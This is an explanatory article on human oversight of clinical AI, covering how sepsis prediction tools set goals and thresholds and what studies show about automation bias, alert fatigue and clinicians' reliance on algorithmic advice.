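# Human oversight of clinical AI: automation bias and the clinician's role in setting and checking algorithmic goals

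## What does it mean for a clinician to oversee a medical algorithm?

Human oversight of clinical AI means giving a clinician (a doctor, a nurse or anyone else who treats patients) the power, and usually the duty, to check what medical software recommends. Most of this software is *clinical decision support*, which gives the clinician a risk score, finding, diagnosis or recommendation about a particular patient. Usually there is a *clinician in the loop*, who sees the output and can accept, change or reject it before it affects the patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this clinician "the final filter", and warns that people do not always review software's output well or consistently. Oversight also applies to the earlier decision about what the software should predict, and the person who makes that decision may never have treated a patient.

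### A sepsis alert from design to bedside

Imagine a hospital that wants software to warn its staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, but sepsis is often hard to recognize while it is developing. The design team first chooses the *objective*, the quantity that training will maximize or minimize. Suppose they choose the number of correct predictions about who will develop sepsis in the next twelve hours. If they had chosen to predict who will die of it, or who would benefit most from antibiotics tonight, the software would have ranked different patients highest.

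The algorithm learns from past patients, so the team needs a *label* for each one, which is the recorded outcome (sepsis or no sepsis) that the algorithm learns to predict. No single test can establish who had sepsis, so the team has to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. They might use the diagnoses on the hospital's bills, or Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that researchers apply to electronic records. Sepsis-3 requires organ function to get worse around the time of a suspected infection. In the records, a "suspected infection" means that a clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics. Either way, the label depends on what the staff did as well as on how ill the patient was.

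The finished model scores every patient's predicted risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and someone sets the *decision threshold*, the score above which an alert appears. A lower threshold catches more cases of sepsis but also raises more false alarms.

The bedside clinician becomes involved only at this point. For example, an alert appears for a woman recovering from a hip operation. Her nurse examines her, takes her temperature and blood pressure, and either calls a doctor or dismisses the alert. Months later, a careful hospital compares all the alerts with what happened to the patients, and adjusts the tool or switches it off.

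Hospitals face these choices with the Epic Sepsis Model, a product of the US health-records company Epic Systems. By August 2025, its second version was running in 731 hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. The same threshold would therefore have performed very differently at the two sites.

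The ratio of false to true alerts also depends on how a hospital counts them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the same model in a three-hospital network around Boston while it ran in "silent mode", with its scores hidden from clinical teams. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. They found about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they counted hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences.

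The snooze function, which silences repeat alerts for a while, is also a design decision. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to use it because there are otherwise so many alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's hour-by-hour ability to tell septic patients from the rest fell almost to chance. The likely reason, they suggest, is that an early false alarm suppresses a later alert that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. They tested the generic version of the model, and one tuned to local patients might be less affected. In either case, a nurse couldn't notice the problem, because muted alerts don't appear on her screen.

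### Control over outputs and control over the goal

The nurse in the example controls individual outputs, one patient at a time, within minutes, using what she can see and measure. The people who choose the label and the threshold, and who later review the results, control the goal. Their decisions affect every patient in the hospital, and they need data from thousands of patients to know whether they decided well.

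Clinicians cannot make up for a mistake in an algorithm's goal, even with faultless work at the bedside, as the first version of the Epic sepsis model shows. Its developers identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, who led an evaluation of the model, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the developers had therefore built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, even though "we know that clinicians miss sepsis."

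To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 patients a year develop sepsis in the imaginary hospital, and the staff, unaided, recognise 800 of them. A tool trained on such records will tend to raise alerts for patients like those 800, at about the time the staff are acting anyway. The nurse checks each alert and correctly confirms sepsis, but the patient gains nothing from her check because the antibiotics are already on their way. Earlier patients who resembled the other 200 went into the training data as "no sepsis", so these 200 get low scores, no alert appears, and the nurse has no output to check.

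An excellent nurse might spot some of the 200 by herself, but she would do so without any help from the tool, and her success would not change the score of the next such patient.

This kind of failure shows up only when someone compares the scores with a different definition of sepsis across many patients. Singh's group in Michigan did that for nearly 40,000 hospitalisations, using a definition closer to the one US health authorities apply. They also removed the scores from patients whom the model had flagged only after a clinician had already intervened. Such models are usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, while Singh's group found 63%. The two sides disagreed about the model's goal,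 specifically what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

The second version is much better. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 82 to 92%, which dropped only slightly when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. However, their Sepsis-3 labels require cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as not having it. The evaluation therefore cannot measure how often the tool misses these patients.

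In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an essay on clinical judgment, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) add two reasons why bedside corrections do not accumulate. First, the diagnostic models they discuss are fixed when regulators clear them, so a clinician's objection corrects only one decision unless the hospital has built a channel to receive it. Second, a model's misses fall on whole groups of patients in every hospital that runs it, while one radiologist's misses are scattered and particular to that radiologist.

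The nurse is still needed. At the thresholds in Wong and colleagues' study, between 13% and 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis, so somebody would still have to check the patients even with a better label.

### What the clinician can check in different systems

A sepsis alert is a risk score, which is hard to check because it concerns the future. A nurse can examine the patient and see whether the vital signs fit the score, but she cannot verify the number itself. If the software puts a patient's risk at 20% and the patient stays well, that outcome alone does not show whether the score was accurate. Checking it requires looking at a large group of patients with the same score to see whether about a fifth of them fell ill.

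*Image readers* mark or grade a finding on a scan, slide or live video, and the clinician can look at the same image. How much that helps depends on the image. Hanhart and Zohar describe fieldwork by the researcher Sarah Lebovitz in three radiology departments, where the software's readings regularly differed from the radiologists' own. The radiologists really investigated these disagreements in only one department. They were reading chest CT, and could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and pull up older scans. Radiologists reading a single X-ray of a hand had almost none of these options, and they accepted or ignored the software's answer without much scrutiny. Image readers can also change how much human checking takes place. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial in which the standard practice was for two radiologists to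 read each mammogram. With software support, the reading workload fell by 44% and the number of cancers found rose.

An assistant built on a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can discuss a case in ordinary language, produces prose such as a summary of the patient's record, a draft letter or a list of possible diagnoses. The clinician can read it, question it and ask for reasons. Someone who knows the patient can catch an invented detail easily enough, but a missing one is harder to notice. If the summary leaves out an allergy, nothing in the text looks wrong, and the clinician will find the gap only by going back to the full record, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing.

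Some systems act without a clinician reviewing each case. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and decides by itself whether to refer the patient to a specialist. In its main trial, with 900 participants, it detected 87% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not, according to Sánchez. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the manufacturer, report three trials of a newer system of the same type, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. A family doctor who uses such a device gets a verdict and an image but generally lacks the training to check one against the other, so nearly all the oversight has to happen in the trials beforehand and the monitoring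 afterwards.

A programme in Utah is moving in this direction with prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic's chatbot renews medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed, except controlled substances. In the first of three phases, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that doctors were still reviewing all the orders and that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. He also reported that, although doctors controlled each output, the five-member state board supervising the system as a whole consisted of AI specialists and included no doctor. The head of the state's medical licensing board said that he and his colleagues had learned of the launch from the news, and 11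 of its members later asked the state to halt the programme.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* collected responses from 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. In the survey, 72% named at least one way they use AI themselves, up from 38% in 2023. The headline figure of 81% is higher because it covers "awareness or use" of AI in the respondent's practice and includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. Much of the reported use involved text, with 39% using AI to summarise research and standards of care and 28% to summarise patients' charts. Only 17% used it to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey also found that 55% wanted their practice to consult them about adopting AI and another 30% wanted to be responsible for its adoption.

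### Names for the errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, so that a person misses or discounts the evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error, which *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured separately in a simulated prescribing system.

A *commission error* is following wrong automated advice. The woman with the new hip has a fast pulse because she is in pain. The doctor has all the signs that the alert is false, but he follows it and starts antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Wrong advice can also lead a clinician to withhold treatment. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, the commission error was leaving out a safe medicine because of a false warning.

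An *omission error* is failing to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a newly qualified nurse might see that a patient has become drowsy and is breathing quickly, but decide not to call the doctor because no alert has appeared. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 paper on nursing, describes a similar scene, in which a novice delays reporting a patient's decline because "the system did not flag anything". A low score can have the same effect as no alert. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical software, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating either one as positive reassurance.

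*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. Unlike automation bias, which can affect a clinician on the first day with a new tool, complacency develops after the tool has built a track record. If the sepsis tool has performed well for a year, ward staff may rush their own routine observations and not be looking closely when it fails.

An *override* is a clinician's decision to act against an algorithm's recommendation, whether or not that decision is right. A nurse who dismisses an alert after examining the patient and finding her stable has overridden it, as has one who dismisses the third alert of the night by reflex, and the hospital's log may record both the same way. Logs that include a reason are more informative, though they can still mislead. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert for patients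 with kidney disease, users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. The reason they chose most often was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is closer to postponing a decision than to rejecting the recommendation.

The aim of oversight is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting an algorithm's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Neither a high agreement rate nor a high override rate is evidence of appropriate reliance. A nurse who dismissed every sepsis alert in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied would have been right about 74 to 87% of the flagged encounters, but would also have dismissed the alerts for every septic patient the tool had found.

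## Why do clinicians defer to software, and when is that a mistake?

Research on deference to software began in aviation. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists working with NASA, argued that cockpit computers meant to reduce human error were also creating new kinds of error, and they called the problem automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows both these errors and the benefit of automation.

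Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. While steering, they watched gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that reported these events and named the button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

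Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or the map. Even so, they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Compared with students without the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12.

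Medicine took up the subject later. Medical researchers had paid far more attention to clinicians who ignore software, according to Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. Its systematic review started with 13,821 papers and kept 74, many of them from aviation. Only four of the healthcare studies were similar enough to pool. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in medication orders. When the computer was wrong, clinicians who saw its output made the wrong decision 26% more often than those who did not (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

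In raw totals, clinicians made 54% of decisions wrongly with the bad advice and 42% without it. The cases were evidently hard, so counting every error made with the bad advice as automation bias would blame the computer for many mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway.

Goddard therefore thought it clearer to count switches, in which a clinician first gives the right answer, then sees the software's advice and changes to a wrong one. Four studies reported switches in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, clinicians who saw the advice changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% of cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in 12%. These studies had no control group, so some clinicians might have changed their answers on a second look without any advice.

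The review also found that inexperienced users followed bad advice more often, but gained the most from the software. Trust in the software made users rely on it more, and confidence in their own judgment made them rely on it less. Heavy workloads and time pressure mostly increased reliance, though in one study harder tasks led users to inspect the data more closely.

### How deference comes about

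Clinicians may defer to software because checking it takes effort. A doctor who receives an ECG with a printed interpretation can work through the tracing herself or accept the printed line, which is usually right. In a conceptual paper on complacency, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that people generally adopt shortcuts that work most of the time, and that understaffing and fatigue make these shortcuts more tempting.

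Experiments give only patchy support to the idea that busier people defer more, as they should if saving effort fully explained deference. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing simulation with 120 medical students, neither more complex cases nor interruptions affected the errors. Skitka's students reported putting in as much effort with the aid as without it. They also steered no better with it, so they apparently hadn't shifted the attention they saved to that task.

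Another explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer one sees. Suppose a doctor reads "pneumonia" on the screen before she opens the chest X-ray. She looks for signs of pneumonia, finds a faint shadow that could be one, and stops before considering a blood clot in the lung. AHRQ describes two habits that would make this worse. Confirmation bias leads people to scrutinise an output less when it matches what they already suspect, and functional fixedness makes it hard to think past the most obvious solution.

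Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found some evidence that expectations can alter what people believe they saw. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

The ECG studies are equally consistent with anchoring and effort-saving, because a wrong final answer doesn't show whether the doctor studied the tracing and misread it or hardly looked at it. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined flying a plane that smelled of smoke, with a computer reporting a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. She told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures over 18 choices. On average the students showed no preference for the computer, and most went with whichever source was more reliable.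 She concluded that the people who followed wrong instructions in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checked them and discounted what they saw.

That conclusion may not carry over fully to medicine. A gauge gives a clear reading, but a faint shadow on an X-ray can support several diagnoses, so the software's suggestion can more easily influence even a doctor who does look at the image.

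Vigilance also falls when errors are rare. If software misses one collapsed lung in every 500 X-rays, a radiologist who rechecks every image finds nothing to correct for days. Each fruitless check makes the next seem less worthwhile, and her attention drifts to work that obviously needs it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Most hospital wards fit that description. In the studies that Goddard reviewed, complacency grew when an aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and people sometimes performed better with a less reliable aid because they stayed alert. Much of that research comes from aviation, so applying it to wards is largely extrapolation.

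A clinician may also defer because she thinks the software is more likely to be right than she is. Goddard cites experiments in which people began with more faith in an automated aid than in a human one, and relied on a system more when they believed it had expert credentials. The review also cites a study in which physicians using software to diagnose skin lesions were more likely to accept its advice when they were less sure of their own diagnosis. LLMs might strengthen this effect because their prose sounds confident, but Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly.

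Doubting the software's accuracy only partly protects people from following its mistakes. Students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. However, students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors.

People who share a task may each feel less responsible for it, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, and this can also happen when a person shares a task with a machine. A nurse who believes that the software is monitoring for sepsis may watch less closely herself, even though the hospital bought it on the assumption that she would keep watching. Skitka's students who believed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and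 0.66 for commission errors. They answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done. In a follow-up with 144 students, adding a second crew member to help monitor the instruments didn't reduce either kind of error.

The pilots' results also suggest that a sense of responsibility matters but is hard to impose. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making pilots accountable for their performance, but the pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. None of these experiments involved clinicians, who have professional duties to their patients and may feel more responsible than students in a simulator.

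David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, health-informatics researchers in Sydney, have emphasised how hard it can be to check whether the software's advice is right. A doctor may need to read only one reference entry to check a warning about two drugs, but years of notes to check a summary of a patient's history. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that users defer more as checking becomes harder. That would also explain why the radiologists in Sarah Lebovitz's fieldwork looked into disagreements over CT scans but seldom over single X-rays.

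When advice is easy to check, people may not defer at all. Goddard describes a study of software that marks suspicious spots on medical images, in which the people reading the images showed no automation bias. The software's false marks were generally unlike human mistakes, so the readers could dismiss them fairly easily.

This explanation also accounts for some of the fall in vigilance. If each check takes two minutes and the software is wrong once in 50 cases, a clinician spends 100 minutes for every error she finds. If the software improves to one error in 500, she spends nearly 17 hours. Hospitals often adopt these tools to reduce clinicians' mental load, and as AHRQ points out, clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit.

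### When it makes sense to follow the machine

Deferring to a more accurate adviser is often rational. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of patients and the software does so for 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Among 1,000 patients, they will disagree on 260, with the software right on 180 and the doctor right on 80. If she can't tell which of them is right when they disagree, she should follow the software every time, which would raise her total from 800 correct answers to 900.

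She would also abandon 80 correct answers for wrong ones. Someone who examined only those 80 cases would conclude that she had a severe automation bias, even though any other policy open to her would have caused more mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on AI explanations, also raises the question of whether superhuman AI should operate independently.

The weak point in this argument is that a doctor can often identify some of the disagreements in which the software is likely to be wrong, because she has information it lacks. For example, beta-blockers slow the heart, so a patient taking them may have a normal pulse while he develops sepsis. If the software treats a normal pulse as reassuring, a doctor who knows he takes beta-blockers has good reason to distrust his low score, however accurate the software is on average.

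She also needs to know that the software is more accurate than she is. A doctor in Michigan who deferred to Epic's first sepsis model because of its published accuracy would have relied on a figure that didn't hold there. Goddard found that studies rarely stated how reliable their software was, which makes it hard to judge whether the participants were wrong to rely on it.

Deference is a mistake when the clinician has evidence that the advice is wrong, or could get it with reasonable effort, and doesn't use it. Skitka's simulator study is a clear case, because the students had gauges they knew were accurate. The ECG studies are less clear, because the doctors had the tracing but many would have misread it even without the computer's advice.

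### Ignoring correct advice

Clinicians can also rely on software too little. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses software from Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers had, and sooner. The developers then ran a randomised trial on live calls, and the software again missed fewer cases than the dispatchers. But dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not. The dispatchers who received the alerts seem to have largely disregarded them.

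No study has established why. Hildt suggests that the dispatchers may have lacked training or trust in the software, which gave no reasons for its alerts. The software also raised relatively many false alarms, and an ambulance sent to one is unavailable to someone else. The dispatchers may therefore have been right to be cautious about individual alerts, even if they lost some of the software's overall benefit.

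*Alert fatigue* is a more gradual form of the problem, in which people who get frequent false or trivial alerts stop paying attention to alerts in general. A nurse who repeatedly interrupts her work to examine a patient and finds nothing wrong starts to dismiss alerts before reading them. At the Boston hospitals' hourly rate of 24 false sepsis alerts for every true one, she could easily dismiss the true one too.

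Alert fatigue, like complacency, comes from experience with a particular system, but in this case the system is usually wrong. Goddard cites one estimate that people stop benefiting from an aid, or stop using it, once its reliability drops below about 70%. That figure doesn't apply directly to sepsis alerts, because a missed case can kill and many false alarms may be worth tolerating to avoid one.

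The same nurse can rely on a system too much and too little. Goddard also cites research that distinguishes how people respond to an alarm from how they respond to a signal that all is well. A nurse who is tired of false alarms may ignore a true one, and later that day take the absence of an alert as a sign that another patient is safe.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

To measure reliance properly, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before she saw the advice. If her final answer agrees with the software, she may have adopted its view or already held it. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, raises this problem with agreement rates. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes measures that use the first answer, such as the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to match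 the advice. These measures show how much people rely on advice, but not whether they were right to.

Two other measures take correctness into account. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both and applies them only when the person's first answer differs from the advice, because initial agreement doesn't clearly show reliance.

*Relative AI reliance* measures how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to the AI's correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* measures how often people whose first answer was right keep it when the AI's advice is wrong. A perfect user would score 100% on both.

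In an invented example, Dr Ahmed and Dr Brown each make a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 100 patients. They each give a first answer, see the software's advice and then give a final answer. Their first answers are the same, and right for 70 patients. The software is right for 85.

| First answer | Software's advice | Patients | Dr Ahmed's final answer is right | Dr Brown's final answer is right |
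|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **83** | **83** |

Dr Ahmed's relative AI reliance is 20 of 25, or 80%, and his relative self-reliance is 3 of 10, or 30%. Dr Brown's relative AI reliance is 60% and her relative self-reliance is 80%. The software raised both doctors' accuracy from 70% to 83%, so a study that reported only average accuracy would find no difference between them. Dr Ahmed accepts most of the useful corrections but gives up seven correct diagnoses. Dr Brown gives up only two but leaves ten of her own mistakes in place, compared with his five.

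The average can rise despite Dr Ahmed's poor self-reliance because the software corrects his wrong answer for 25 patients and contradicts his right answer for only 10. His 20 corrections therefore outweigh his seven new mistakes.

Experiments have found the two measures moving in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used a simpler overall measure of appropriate reliance and found that explanations raised it by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. Yet participants correctly overrode wrong advice only 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them, a difference that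 could be due to chance.

Neither measure alone can show that a clinician is biased. A third doctor who always followed the software would score 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and would be right for 85 patients, two more than either colleague. To decide whether he was wrong to defer, one would still need to know whether he could have recognised the ten bad recommendations.

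The measures also leave out the five patients for whom the doctor and the software made the same mistake, even though false reassurance from the software could harm these patients. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found several competing approaches and little work on which are valid across fields.

Relative self-reliance is especially hard to estimate for good software, because it depends on cases in which the software is wrong and the clinician is right. If the software were wrong about only one patient in 100, a study of 100 patients would include at most one or two such cases. Experimenters can create more of them by planting wrong advice, as in a mammography study that Sánchez reviews, in which 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. Clinicians who see that many errors may become more suspicious of the software than they would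 be of a product that rarely fails.

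## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Most of the evidence comes from *vignette studies*, experiments in which clinicians judge written or simulated cases instead of treating patients. The researchers know the right answer to each case and usually make some of the software's advice wrong on purpose. The reported rates of following wrong advice range from a few per cent to a large majority, partly because the studies compared wrong advice with different baselines.

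In a hypothetical example, doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with right advice from software and 55% with wrong advice. A study that compares right advice with wrong advice would find a fall of 30 points, but only 15 of those points are harm from wrong advice. The other 15 are the benefit of right advice.

### Two experiments from 2023

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

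Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so these drops of 37 to 60 points reflect both the loss of correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. Still, the very experienced group rated nearly half of the 12 mammograms correctly, so the images can't have been impossible to read.

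In the same year, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which does have an unaided baseline. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two vignettes came without AI input and served as the baseline. Six came with a model's predictions, and in three of those the model was systematically biased, so it erred in a consistent direction.

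Without AI, the participants' diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time. The biased predictions lowered that to 61.7%, a net loss of about 15% of their correct diagnoses. This effect is much smaller than the one Dratsch found, but it is a cleaner estimate of the harm.

Jabbour and colleagues also tested a popular safeguard, which is to show clinicians what the model relied on so that they might notice when it relied on the wrong thing. About half of the participants saw such an explanation with each prediction. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the trial, reports that the standard model's predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by 4.4 points over the baseline. With the biased model, participants who saw explanations were right 63.9% of the time, about two points better than those who did not, and the difference could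 easily be due to chance.

### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of LLMs would catch the models' mistakes. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

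Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, then scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The group with error-free advice also ranked the correct diagnosis as most likely in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

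These averages probably understate the effect of a single piece of bad advice, because they cover all six cases and the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the rate of correct diagnoses fell by about 29 points in the cases where the advice was wrong. Also, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the flawed-advice group never saw the errors.

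The course didn't fully protect the physicians from automation bias, but it may have helped them. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether it did, because every participant had taken the course. Reminders might also help, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that tested one reminder with 72 AI-trained physicians. Qazi and colleagues, like Dratsch, had no group working without AI, so their 14-point difference also combines the loss of correct advice with the harm from wrong advice.

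### When patients' outcomes contradict the software

The physicians in Qazi's study never learned whether their diagnoses were right. On a ward, doctors sometimes find out because the patient recovers or gets worse, so they might gradually learn to distrust bad software. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors, recruited through an online survey platform.

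Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, because both groups responded identically.

In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, the drug worked: 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the "high-sensitivity" patients but only 56% of the "low-sensitivity" patients. That difference meant about five fewer recoveries for every 30 patients labelled low-sensitivity. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average rating was 69.5 for the high-sensitivity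 group and 51 for the low-sensitivity group.

The second experiment, with 118 doctors, used a drug that had no effect. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the high group and 37% of the low group, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, when the correct rating was zero for both.

The doctors' choices made the evidence harder to interpret. In the second experiment, a typical doctor gave the drug to 23 or 24 of the high-sensitivity patients and saw about 16 recover. She gave it to 11 of the low-sensitivity patients and saw about 8 recover. If she remembered only the recoveries that followed treatment, she would conclude that the drug worked, and that it worked better in the first group. To judge the drug correctly, she would have had to consider the 25 or so patients she left untreated, most of whom also recovered. Vinas and colleagues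 found some support for this explanation. Doctors who gave the drug to more low-sensitivity patients tended to rate it as more effective for them (a correlation of 0.57).

The doctors understandably trusted the labels at first. They knew nothing else about the patients, and Vinas and colleagues concede that participants probably assumed someone had validated the system. The doctors' ratings after 60 patients are harder to defend. Even allowing for chance, a careful tally would not have come close to justifying a score of 68 for a useless drug.

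That second mistake, though, is only partly due to AI. Even when no software is involved, people often believe a useless treatment works if most patients recover anyway. The labels account only for the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients.

In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their view of this system's reliability measurably affected how they treated the patients.

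### Right answers that experts gave up

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted how often experts changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their 28 participants worked in pathology, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing.

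The participants judged 20 images unaided, then judged the same images two weeks later with an estimate from software. This time the estimates, including the mistakes, came from a real model, which the researchers trained on one collection of breast-cancer images and then used on images from other collections as well. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

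Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25%. The experts made 560 estimates with the software. In 67 of them, they switched to the software's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

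Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation-bias rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in the older studies that Goddard reviewed. But the 560 estimates include those where the software was right and those where the expert was already wrong, so 7% understates how often experts abandoned a right answer when the software contradicted it. If the software had contradicted a right answer 150 times, for example, the 38 changes would mean that the experts gave way in about a quarter of those cases.

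However, some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the software. Estimates of this kind are known to vary widely, and an expert who says 22% might say 28% two weeks later. A group that repeated the task without software would have shown how often that happens.

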